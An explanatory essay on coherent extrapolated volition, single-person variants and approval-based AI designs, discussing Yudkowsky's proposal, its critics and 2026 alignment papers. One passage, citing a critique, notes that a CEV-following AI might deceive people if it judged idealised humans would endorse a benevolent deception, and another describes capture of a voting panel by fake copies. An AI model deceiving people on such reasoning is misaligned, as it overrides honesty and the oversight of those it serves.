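# Coherent extrapolated volition, its single-person variants and AI that acts on human approval

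## Decisions, approval and volition as guides for an AI

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very capable artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that such a system should do what humankind would want if people knew more and had reflected longer, and should act only where those wishes agree. A person's "volition" here is what they would want given relevant knowledge and reflection, rather than what they now decide or ask for, and "extrapolation" means predicting it. Some simpler designs extrapolate only one person's volition. Others drop extrapolation and have the AI put each plan to a person, or to a simulated copy of a person, for approval. A few of these shut the AI down when not enough people approve.

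The designs come from Yudkowsky's paper and from proposals posted on internet forums, mainly in 2011 and 2012. Nobody has built any of them, and Yudkowsky warned that his paper stated what he wanted without explaining how to achieve it.

### The trouble with writing the goal down

Yudkowsky considers an AI that is extremely good at bringing about whatever its goal describes, so a slightly wrong description can ruin the result. Suppose designers want an AI to make people happy, and they train it with pictures of smiling humans as the reward. The training gives the AI a test for smiles rather than happiness, and the easiest way to make enormous numbers of things that pass the test involves no people. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI covers the solar system with tiny molecular smiley faces.

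Good results in training would not expose the error, because smiles and happy people appear together in the training examples. *Magical Categories* illustrates this with a story, whose origin cannot be traced, about an army neural network. In the story, researchers trained the network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone until it sorted all of them correctly. But the network might have only memorized the 100 photographs, which would not help it find a tank in a new one.

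Better training would help with this, but a description can be accurate as far as it goes and still leave things out. Yudkowsky puts the problem in terms of a utility function, a formula that gives each state of the world, x, a number for how good it is. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of many parts:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Suppose also that designers manage to write down the first ten. An AI that maximises those ten has no reason to preserve anything that the other 235 measure. For example, it would keep people from harm by taking away their liberty, as the robots do in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*. Yudkowsky grants that human psychology does not follow such a formula, but he considers that mismatch minor compared with the missing 235 terms.

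### Fred and the two boxes

If designers cannot write the goal down, the AI can take its lead from people, but much then depends on what exactly it takes from them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but his helper knows it is in box B. The helper could reasonably tell Fred, open both boxes, hand over box B, or let Fred make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Yudkowsky objects to a helper who hands over box A and sees no problem because Fred got what he asked for.

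Fred's *decision* is box A. An AI that follows decisions does what Fred says, even when he is mistaken. Fred's *volition* is box B, which he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. An AI that follows volition works this out from a model of Fred and need not ask him. Fred's *approval* lies between the two. It is the answer he gives when someone shows him a plan ("I will give you box B, because the diamond is in it"). Fred judges the plan as he is today, and an AI that follows approval acts only if he accepts.

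Approval and volition agree in most everyday help. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the idea, describes a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you imagine your friend would want it if they knew what you know, and nobody would call that presumptuous.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to measure how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The person's actual decision has a distance of zero. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. Approval can therefore match volition at short distances but stops matching it somewhere beyond them.

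Small changes to Fred's story make his approval and his volition diverge. Suppose that Fred refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in box B, and would still be indignant on finding box A empty. He would reject the plan that gets him the diamond. Extrapolation does not cleanly solve this problem either, because Fred's volition contradicts itself, which Yudkowsky calls being muddled. Or suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of computers, and the helper asks him what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred might nod at a proposal, but his nod would be very weak evidence that the proposal was good. He would need years of study to judge the code, and his present self might not recognise the person he became. Yet some of his present wishes are relevant, since he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips even though he does not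 know what a paperclip is.

When approval and volition conflict, Yudkowsky sides with approval if the helper is another human being. A friend should not extrapolate past the point where Fred would readily agree, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that. Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to a very powerful AI, which he compares to a genie. If the genie explains why a wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop arguing, and it then grants the wish, Yudkowsky thinks it has not helped Fred.

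The argument is persuasive about the genie but less so as a case for trusting extrapolation, because it assumes a helper that predicts Fred much better than a friend could, and a bad prediction may be hard to recognise. Yudkowsky makes this point himself, joking that a designer could put a potted plant in Fred's place, read his wishes from the waving leaves, and call the procedure extrapolation. If an AI needs Fred's approval, he can reject a bad prediction. An AI that follows his volition over a long distance lacks that check, because by definition today's Fred cannot follow the reasoning.

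### Specifying a procedure instead of a goal

Designers who rely on volition specify a way of finding out what the AI should bring about, rather than specifying the outcome itself. This approach is called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Paul Christiano also offered what he believed to be the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not think it an adequate solution. Approval designs are indirect in a looser sense. They also let people decide what the AI should do, but they determine which plans may go ahead and need not determine any final goal.

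Later writers usually cite CEV rather than the other proposals in this family. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as an early version of indirect normativity, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) calls it perhaps the most popular framing of what an AI should optimise.

Part of the attraction is that people who disagree about the answer may still agree about how to look for it. Arbital's analogy is two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron, one believing it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, or with 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ as a compromise. Both could accept an AI that reasons by probability theory, prefers simple hypotheses and works out the mass for itself. The hope is that people with different moral views could similarly agree on what question to give an AI, preferably before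 anyone has seen its answer. The analogy is imperfect, because an electron has one mass, whereas two people might want different things however long they reflected. Arbital allows for this, and considers it unlikely that all humans carry the same moral questions.

The people who choose an AI's goal may also make mistakes that nobody can yet see. In a thought experiment on Arbital, ancient Greeks have to give a superintelligent AI its goal. If they wrote the goal directly, they might choose glorious deaths in battle, and every later generation would be bound by that choice. A procedure that takes account of what the Greeks would come to think gives them some chance of correcting their errors.

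Designers still have to choose the procedure, and Yudkowsky accepts that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. Specifying a target also remains difficult. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) divides that problem into a normative part (what the target should be), an epistemic part (what people in fact want, and what actions will lead to) and a dynamic part (what happens when the target changes). In those terms, CEV shifts most of the difficulty to the epistemic part. Designers no longer need to know what is good, but the AI has to predict what people would want under conditions that nobody has observed. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* finds it unclear how an AI would do that. Arbital considers CEV far too hard for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI, and suggests that a project might agree on it for its second.

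*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI to human aspirations, also prefers an idealised target to people's present choices, but objects that CEV needs a solution to "the whole extrapolation problem". It instead proposes a minimum set of fixed requirements: accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. An AI that follows CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humans would endorse some benevolent deception, whereas an AI with honesty as a fixed requirement would not. Writing these requirements by hand brings back some of the risk of leaving things out, although a short list of limits is easier to write than a full account of what people value.

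### One person or many, now or on reflection

An *approver* is the person, simulated copy or panel that must accept a plan before the AI acts. A *simulated copy* is a model of a particular person. It can be anything from a hypothetical whole-brain emulation to a language model with that person's data. The *reference group* is the people whose volitions or approvals the AI takes into account. It can be all living humans, as in Arbital's version of CEV, or a single individual.

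The designs differ in whether the AI follows people's current judgement or the judgement they would reach with more knowledge and reflection. They also differ in whether it follows one person's judgement or that of many people.

| | One person | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| **Present judgement** | Designer's copy: a simulated copy of the designer must approve each plan | Voting panel: copies of many people vote on each plan, and the AI may shut down if too few approve |
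| **Extrapolated judgement** | Personal extrapolated volition: the AI acts on what one person would want on reflection | CEV: the AI acts where the extrapolated wishes of humankind agree |

The designer's copy and the voting panel both appeared in *The Friendly AI Game*, a forum thread of March 2011. One participant said the designer's copy sounded like a one-person CEV. The comparison is partly right because both designs take a single person as their input, but the copy judges plans with the designer's present mind, while personal extrapolated volition improves the mind before consulting it.

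The participant's wording was not unusual. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki page on the forum where much of this debate took place, notes that people often use "CEV" for what an idealised version of one person would want. This usage is partly justified because one person's wishes can also fail to cohere, and the page quotes Yudkowsky as saying that an AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated human. It is still clearer to keep "CEV" for humankind, because a one-person design doesn't have to combine different people's wishes and so avoids a whole class of problems that CEV faces.

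The line between present and extrapolated judgement is blurry. A copy of the designer that gets an hour to read a plan uses the designer's judgement more or less as it is, but if the copy gets a library and several decades, its verdict becomes an extrapolation. Yudkowsky similarly describes the ideal result of extrapolation as the opinion a mind would have after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year and growing up for fifty years.

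He objects to letting everyone vote directly on what the AI does because people's decisions do not match their volitions. But he expects the mismatch to shrink as people become wiser and better informed, and at some point their direct votes could replace the extrapolation. If he is right, the voting panel might be a good arrangement eventually, though not at the start.

Approval and volition also play different roles in how an AI plans. An approver can only accept or reject the plans the AI presents, so something else has to generate those plans. A volition has to supply the goal that the AI's plans are meant to achieve.

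### Three meanings of "one person's will"

Critics of these designs often warn that an AI built for everybody could end up carrying out one person's will. This warning can mean different things, each of which needs a different remedy.

Sometimes the worry concerns *the choice of input*. The designers have picked one person as the whole reference group, as they do openly with the designer's copy and with personal extrapolated volition, so it matters who that person is and how much reflection would improve them. LessWrong lists an April 2026 post titled *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*.

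The *combining rule*, which turns many people's wishes into one result, can also favour a single person, even when the AI takes everyone into account. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual rankings into a common one, calls a person a dictator if their strict preferences always become the group's ranking, whatever the others prefer. Such a person need not have sought the position or even know about it. Rules can also favour a small minority without producing a dictator in this strict sense. Thomas Cederborg criticised a bargaining procedure that starts from a lottery for sole control, because a few participants who would do terrible things if they won could extract enormous concessions from everyone else. Yudkowsky accepted this criticism in a 2023 note on Arbital.

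Someone can also take control of the procedure, which is called *capture*, even if the reference group is broad and the combining rule is fair on paper. A reply in *The Friendly AI Game* describes an attacker who feeds a voting panel fake copies, gets it to redefine whose approval counts so that only the fakes qualify, and then rules the world. Designers can do something similar with less effort. Yudkowsky considers a version of CEV that gives more weight to the wise and kind, and says that programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into it would be taking over the world by proxy.

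Widening the reference group answers the complaint about input, but it doesn't fix a bad combining rule or keep the fake copies out.

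## How Coherent Extrapolated Volition is meant to work

CEV faces two problems: it covers everyone alive, who want different things, and nobody can predict with certainty what people would want after more learning and reflection. Yudkowsky addressed both in 2004 in one sentence, which he described as poetic. The first part describes what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together for longer. The rest limits the AI to acting where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". The AI must also extrapolate and interpret those wishes as people would want it to.

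### Why Fred's volition spares Steve

The case of Fred and his two boxes illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" covers what a person would want if they had more time to think. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see and prefer a simpler plan using only three ropes and a teddy bear. The phrase also covers thinking better, for instance with more neurons, but the harder the result is for the present person to understand, the greater its distance.

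In both examples the person still wants the diamond or the banana, and only the means change. Extrapolating what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were" can change the goal itself. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, saying that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. An AI that can look inside Fred's mind finds that this is a rationalisation and that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he learns that such beings are a myth. It then predicts that if Fred hated less, he would be horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, and classes this as a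 medium-distance extrapolation.

The AI reaches this result without applying a moral standard of its own, because Fred wishes he were free of hatred. Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what humans wish they were. If Fred were proud of his hatred, this clause would not correct it. Steve's safety would then depend on how the AI combines Fred's wish with the wishes of other people, including Steve's.

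The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the AI has to model how people influence one another, including the social forces that make them kinder. Someone who made all their decisions alone in a padded cell would become a different person from someone who lived among others. The AI may leave out influences that people would rather be without. Yudkowsky concedes that social life is probably impossible to predict in detail, but he thinks the same is true of a single person, and he asks the AI only for the features it can predict.

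"Converges" refers to humanity's possible futures. Some of these depend on decisions that people have not yet made, and where the extrapolation branches in this way, the AI should keep the options open and wait. "Coheres" refers to agreement between people, which the AI measures by more than the number who agree.

Finally, people get a say in how the AI extrapolates them. Before extrapolating Fred's volition, it asks which of his desires he would want it to consider. This could become circular, because the AI can't ask what Fred would mean by "wisdom" if he were wiser without already having a definition of wisdom. Yudkowsky therefore proposes working in rounds. The AI asks what Fred would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, uses the answer to extrapolate a wiser Fred, and asks that Fred what wisdom is. It repeats this in the hope that the answer stops changing, though each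 round adds distance. The phrase "interpreted as we wish" goes further and lets the whole procedure rewrite or replace itself.

### How far to trust an extrapolated wish

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how reliable an extrapolated wish is, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

*Spread* is unpredictability. Your volition about a banana has no spread if the AI can tell that you will want one tomorrow, but it has spread if the AI can only estimate a 30% chance that you will. The uncertainty can come from physical chance, missing information or a calculation too large to carry out.

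*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Suppose you would not want a banana if you got it, but would complain if you didn't. Even a helper that predicted both reactions perfectly would not know what to do for you.

*Distance*, the difficulty of explaining the wish to the present person, also depends on how firm the steps were that led to it.

A clause can make these measures better or worse. If you can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, your indecision creates spread, but a nicer version of you might predictably move to Australia, which would remove the spread. But if you are unsure what kind of person you want to be, that uncertainty can carry over to a huge number of later choices.

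Predicting a population may be easier than predicting a person. In the paper's question-and-answer section, Yudkowsky describes an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition, but cannot identify which ones. His proposal relies on something like this because he wants the AI to avoid simulating anyone in so much detail that the simulation is itself a person, which may limit how accurately it can predict individuals. He also worries that this restriction might bias the results, and leaves that problem open.

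### Coherence and influence

An extrapolated wish has *coherence* when many people strongly share it, their wishes are neither muddled nor spread, and no strong disagreement opposes it. Coherence rises as more people agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, although muddled opposition lowers it less. Yudkowsky adds that countering coherence should be easier than creating it.

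Under coherent extrapolated volition, a minority can hold back a majority. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel out a minor, muddled preference the other way held by 60%, because most of the 60% barely care and partly contradict themselves.

*Influence* is what the AI does about coherent wishes. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI needs relatively little agreement to prevent one narrow kind of future, since nearly everything else remains possible, but much more to steer people into one, since that rules out nearly everything else. A sweeping ban would need more agreement than a narrow one because it prevents more.

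Positive instructions also lose force faster than prohibitions as distance, muddle and spread increase. Suppose there is an 80% chance our very distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons no one alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

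### An illustration with ten people

Yudkowsky gives no formula for this, so the following example is only an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose ten people have extrapolated wishes about removing everybody's need to sleep. The AI can remove it or prevent anyone from removing it. If neither option has enough support, the AI leaves the matter alone.

Each wish has a strength from 0 to 10. A muddled wish counts for half. All of the wishes are at medium distance, so a wish to go ahead keeps 0.5 of its weight, while a wish to prevent it keeps 0.8:

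weight = strength × clarity × distance factor

The AI removes the need for sleep only if total support exceeds total opposition by at least 12. It prevents the change if total opposition exceeds total support by at least 4.

| Extrapolated wishes | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mildly for (strength 2, muddled), one strongly against (strength 10, clear), three indifferent | 6 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3 | 10 × 1 × 0.8 = 8 | Prevents it |
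| One strongly for (strength 10, clear), six mildly against (strength 2, muddled), three indifferent | 10 × 1 × 0.5 = 5 | 6 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.8 | Leaves it alone |
| Nine for (strength 4, clear), one strongly against (strength 10, clear) | 9 × 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 18 | 10 × 1 × 0.8 = 8 | Leaves it alone |
| Ten for (strength 4, clear) | 10 × 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 20 | 0 | Removes the need for sleep |

One person with a strong, clear wish can stop six people who mildly want a change, but can't impose the change on six people who mildly oppose it. A single strong objector can also stop nine people who clearly want to go ahead. Whether that is good protection or an unreasonable veto depends on the numbers. If the threshold for going ahead were 9 instead of 12, the nine could go ahead despite the objection.

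The example also assumes that the AI can measure different people's wishes on the same scale. Yudkowsky treats strength as a quantity, but he does not explain how to compare Fred's 10 with Steve's 4. The formal rules for combining people's wishes have to deal with this problem.

### A first procedure that can replace itself

Programmers have to write a procedure for extrapolating volitions before there is any extrapolated volition to consult. Yudkowsky calls this first procedure the *initial dynamic*. The programmers should try to make it perfect, but it only has to work well enough to answer a question such as what procedure people would want in its place, or what code humanity would want to run. The answer might be an improved form of CEV, a constitution, a way of making laws, or no AI of this kind. If the system finds that people's extrapolated selves would not want it to act on extrapolated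 volitions, it replaces itself with something they would prefer or shuts down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky sees this as an escape hatch that follows from the design, so nobody has to add it.

He therefore wants the initial dynamic to avoid choices that people could not later undo. For example, he would rather start with one volition for humankind than give every person an AI that follows their own volition. Humankind's volition could decide to switch to individual ones, but he argues that separate volitions could not redesign the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

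Because of this principle, he had to revise the paper almost as soon as he had written it. He had been using CEV both as an initial dynamic, which is a process for finding out what people want to build, and as what he calls a "Nice Place to Live", a world that people might want to live in for a while, run by a few background rules that anyone could learn. One such rule today is that people grow weaker and sicker with age, and he would like the opposite. He wanted to keep his ideas about the Nice Place to Live out of the initial dynamic because they were guesses, made it more complicated, and might be hard to remove later.

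Two days after writing the rules about coherence and influence, he moved them into the same category. If every change needs broad agreement, so does any change to that requirement, and the programmers' first attempt could become almost impossible to replace. He now thought a sufficiently strong win might need to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic completely, without compromise. The old rules could stay only if they did not prevent this.

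By the time he published, Yudkowsky had already demoted the best-known details of CEV, including the 10% that can counter the 60% and the higher bar for "do this". He had good reason, since a bad first procedure that nobody can change would be a disaster. But the revision weakens the protection those rules offered, because a minority that could block an ordinary decision might be unable to block a rewrite of the rules for making decisions.

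Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable starting points, or "initial dynamics", might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He is not troubled by this as long as people end up somewhere good. But it means that "what humanity would want" may have several correct answers, and the programmers' choice of starting point may decide which one people get.

### When the extrapolation is too chaotic

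Yudkowsky uses "chaos" to mean spread and muddle together. When there is too much chaos, a young AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely".

The programmers may try more than one definition of what people "want" before giving up, but only within tight limits. Yudkowsky describes a search that varies how far the AI extrapolates and tries two orders for its steps. The search may look only for coherence, and it should stop at a good enough answer rather than the best one. If nothing coheres, the AI should conclude that humankind doesn't want anything in this sense, and stop. He would also have a person, the Last Judge, check that the answer makes sense.

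The limits matter because someone who tries enough definitions will eventually find one that seems to work. Arbital, Yudkowsky's later account, warns projects against making a dozen attempts, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were hidden.

A controlled shutdown protects people when the AI detects that its extrapolation is confused, but does much less when the AI is confidently wrong. If the extrapolation goes wrong in a way that also makes its answers look clear and unanimous, the measured spread and muddle will be low, and nothing will trigger the shutdown.

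### Does CEV assume that everyone would agree?

Critics often take CEV to assume that all disagreement would disappear with enough thought. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, cite Yudkowsky in describing a view of society as a group with a deep and perhaps hidden shared objective, whose members disagree only because of misunderstandings. They prefer to say that societies work because they have ways of resolving conflicts, even though their members want different things and no argument will change that. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) also cites Yudkowsky and calls the assumption an "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It rejects the axiom and treats disagreement as possibly permanent.

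CEV doesn't assume that people's volitions will cohere, so objections to that assumption, though reasonable, don't apply to it. When people asked Yudkowsky how the procedure forces volitions to cohere, he answered that it doesn't, and that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. He also thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand moral theory for everyone to discover. Where people still disagree, the AI is supposed to do less. In Arbital's example, people coherently want not to be eaten by an AI that makes paperclips, but they want many different pizza toppings, so the AI should protect them from the paperclip maker and not interfere with their pizzas.

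Yudkowsky does expect people to agree more than they do now, so the misreading has some basis. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which the first clauses would correct. Others come from impulses that people would rather not have. He also argues that kind wishes reinforce each other while hostile ones cancel out. For example, the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other conflict, but those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone.

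That last argument is weaker than it looks, because hatreds cancel when two sides of similar strength hate each other, but if a large majority hates the same small minority, the hatred adds up just as love does. Yudkowsky admits elsewhere in the paper that he cannot rule out that most extrapolated volitions would be selfish.

CEV needs some overlap, but how much depends on what people expect from it. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" from the AI, meaning enough help to get humanity through its most urgent dangers, and would want to decide the rest of their future themselves. Agreement on not being killed might be sufficient for that. Using CEV to settle contested moral questions would require far more agreement, and the lasting disagreement that Leibo and colleagues describe would be a serious obstacle.

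### Hibbard and the forum critics

Some critics doubt that the procedure would produce an answer. Hibbard (2005) responded to the paper a year after it appeared, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation). He pointed out that any prediction is a range of possible futures, each with a probability, and that no single volition may hold across all of them. Because even the laws of physics are unsettled, he found it hard to imagine that CEV would converge, however powerful the AI.

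Yudkowsky's paper already contains a partial reply. He calls this kind of uncertainty "spread", and the AI is supposed to look for wishes that hold across most of the range of possible futures. Even without knowing which future will happen, it can predict that people in nearly all of them would rather not be dead. Hibbard may still be right about subtler questions, where different futures would produce people with different wishes.

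Hibbard's next point is harder to answer. If CEV fails to converge and the AI shuts itself down safely, people are no worse off than before, but other groups can still build dangerous AIs by other methods. Hibbard thought a small institute was unlikely to finish first anyway, with Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense as competitors. He also objected to Yudkowsky's advice to ignore the politics of AI.

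Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had not explained how an AI would recognise a volition. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of training an AI on smiles, yet wrote of a system that would change its rules if people screamed. Hibbard took this to mean that the AI would have to recognise human emotions reliably, which Yudkowsky said other systems would fail to do. The comparison is a little unfair, because CEV works from a model of a person's mind and the screams stand for regret that the AI predicts. But Yudkowsky still doesn't explain how the AI would get from that model to a volition, which is the central step of the proposal. He writes only that the AI takes its knowledge of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition.

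Hibbard's claim that CEV aims at a final state for humanity is less convincing. Yudkowsky does write about final procedures, but he wanted CEV to give people breathing space to grow up and did not expect them to use it forever.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which the LessWrong user XiXiDu had posted by early March 2012, questions whether there is any volition to find. A hunter-gatherer wants to hunt well and become chief of his tribe. In other circumstances, the same man might have become a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about abstract problems. XiXiDu argues that the man doesn't "really" want either life more than the other, because values depend on circumstances. Learning can also change what someone wants instead of helping them get it. A person might be inclined to cooperate until a course in game theory persuades them to betray others for a bigger payoff.

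XiXiDu had observed that nobody watches a film they already know, and that people who knew more would lose some of their present desires in the same way. One commenter on the post replied that CEV is based on what a wiser version of you thinks you should have, not what that version wants for itself, and that you can recommend a film without wanting to see it again. Another denied that game theory had changed anybody's goals, saying it could show people a better way to get what they already wanted, or it could confuse them. A third argued that an answer that depends on circumstances is still an answer, but it has to cover many cases instead of one.

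The third reply is correct but incomplete, because CEV requires a choice of circumstances under which to extrapolate the hunter. If his own wishes don't settle this, and different kinds of education would turn him into very different people, his volition has a great deal of spread, and the AI should hold back. In that case, XiXiDu's objection would show that CEV achieves little, rather than that it does harm. The danger is that designers might build in one course of education without noticing. The AI would then see only the mathematician which that education produces, and would confidently report that this is what the hunter wanted all along.

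### From the first AI to the second

In 2004, Yudkowsky intended CEV for the first superintelligence. His group would solve the technical problems, start the AI before anyone else built a dangerous one, and have it give humanity first aid.

Arbital's later version keeps the central idea but simplifies it to three directions in which the AI should extrapolate each person: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and better self-understanding and self-control. For example, someone who wants green shoes outlawed and believes their motives are good might change their mind after seeing how bitter they feel towards people who wear them. Self-understanding serves much the same purpose here as "the people we wished we were" did in Fred's case. None of the three directions corresponds to "had grown up farther together", so the later version puts less emphasis on how people would shape one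 another.

The two accounts also treat failure differently. In the 2004 account, if the AI found that humanity wants nothing coherent, it had to accept that answer. Arbital still has the AI ignore particular questions on which people don't agree, but treats a total lack of coherence as a fault in the method. It argues that there must be *some* way to help a large group, such as giving pizza to starving people, and that a definition of volition that can't find one is probably silly. This is plausible for starvation, but it also makes it easier for a project to explain away a result that should have stopped it, which is presumably why Arbital warns against trying too many definitions.

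The largest change is in the timing. Arbital recommends attempting CEV only with extreme confidence that one can align an AI with a complicated goal. It proposes first building a "Task AGI", an advanced AI that carries out limited jobs for its operators, starting with removing the immediate danger. CEV would come afterward, as an answer to what everyone can agree to try next. Arbital leaves CEV for later because it gives an AI an open-ended mission with nobody directing it, its definition refers back to itself, and even a phrase such as "know more" is hard to specify. The designers might first need an AI that understands what people mean by their instructions, and then have to explain CEV to it.

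Building a Task AGI before CEV partly answers Hibbard's point about competitors. A Task AGI that has already dealt with the immediate danger would give people time to cope if CEV failed to converge. But CEV no longer provides that initial protection, so the whole plan depends on a different system working first.

Yudkowsky later became even more doubtful. In a 2023 note accepting Cederborg's criticism, he wrote that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to try, even with a long time to deliberate. On that view, people might have to become considerably smarter before attempting it.

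### CEV in the alignment papers of 2026

Work on alignment targets in 2026 uses CEV mainly for comparison. In *Position*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan object that CEV is "volitional all the way down" because it treats whatever idealised people would want as correct by definition, with no outside standard to check it against. They point out that CEV already includes two of their own fixed requirements, accuracy and competence, since an AI must know more than you do to work out what you would want if you knew more. Researchers can test today's models for accuracy, but they can't test an extrapolated volition in the same way because they can't ask the extrapolated people.

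*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that human values do not define a unique target that stays the same over time. It proposes that designers name a particular target and then test, at least in principle, whether a system meets it. CEV handles changing values better than a fixed list would, because it can rewrite itself as people's extrapolated wishes change. The lack of a unique target is a harder problem for CEV, since Yudkowsky allowed for several equally good endpoints.

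In *Positive Alignment*, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to help people flourish, which is close to Yudkowsky's aim, but they want individuals and communities to keep deciding for themselves what flourishing means. They favour many centres of oversight over a single one, and they distinguish guidance that people have agreed to from goals that experts set for them. CEV is hard to classify under this distinction because it acts only on what predicted versions of people would agree to, without asking the actual people.

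## Extrapolating one person

An AI that follows CEV needs one method for extrapolating each person and another for combining the results. If the reference group has only one member, the AI doesn't need the second method. It still has to extrapolate that person and model the people who would influence them, but those people's wishes no longer count in their own right. In the example where Fred wants to kill Steve, Steve could be protected by Fred's wish to be free of hatred or by his own wish to live. Under Fred's personal extrapolated volition, only Fred's wish to be free of hatred could protect him.

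Writers disagree about what to call the extrapolated volition of one person. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) distinguish "Personal CEV" from "Global CEV" in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. A commenter on Habryka's forum post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) objects that "coherent" refers to combining several people, and that extrapolation already resolves any inconsistency within one person. The commenter's example is someone who values a feeling of heat in the mouth without knowing that spices and hot food cause it in different ways. After learning this, the person might value spiciness, warmth, both or neither, and the commenter thinks the person's own wishes about how to be extrapolated should decide which. The example shows that one person can have several acceptable extrapolations.

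### Does my volition already include yours?

One argument for choosing your own volition over everybody's comes up often in forum debates about CEV. Suppose you care about other people. If you would, on reflection, want everyone's wishes to count equally, then an AI that follows your volition will count them equally. If you would want to protect people from a cruel majority, it will do that too. You seem to lose nothing by extrapolating only your own volition, since the AI will still take other people into account to whatever extent you would endorse.

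In symbols, let V(x) be the score that your extrapolated self would give to an outcome x. An AI that follows your volition picks the outcome x* with the highest score. If a group procedure would have led to some outcome g, then

V(x*) ≥ V(g)

because the AI could have picked g as well. This is true by definition, whatever the group procedure is and whatever you value. It would be equally true for a sadist.

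Extrapolating one person's volition guarantees little to anyone else, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI can bring about one of three outcomes. Fred's extrapolated self scores each one by adding what Fred gets to w times what Steve gets, where w is how much Fred would care about Steve on reflection.

| Outcome | Fred gets | Steve gets | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = −0.5 |
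|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both do well | 8 | 8 | **12** | 8.8 | 4 |
| Fred takes most | 10 | 2 | 11 | **10.2** | 9 |
| Steve suffers | 9 | −10 | 4 | 8 | **14** |

If Fred cares about Steve half as much as about himself, acting on Fred's volition gives Steve a good life. If he cares a tenth as much, Steve gets 2. The outcome changes at a weight of one third, so Fred can be quite fond of Steve and still leave him with very little. If Fred enjoys Steve's pain, the weight is negative and he chooses the last outcome. In all three cases Fred gets what he would most want, so the argument holds for him.

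The promise to Fred also depends on perfect extrapolation. Suppose his true weight is 0.5 but the AI estimates it as 0.1. It picks the second outcome, which the real extrapolated Fred scores at 11, while a group procedure that chose the first would have given him 12. A mistake about one person goes straight into the result when nobody else's wishes can oppose it. With many people, independent mistakes may partly cancel, and Steve's objection would at least register. (A mistake in the method itself would affect everyone's extrapolation in the same way, so adding people would not remove it.)

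This also assumes that the same outcomes are available either way. People who would cooperate with a project that serves everyone might fight one that serves only Fred, which may put his favourite outcome out of reach.

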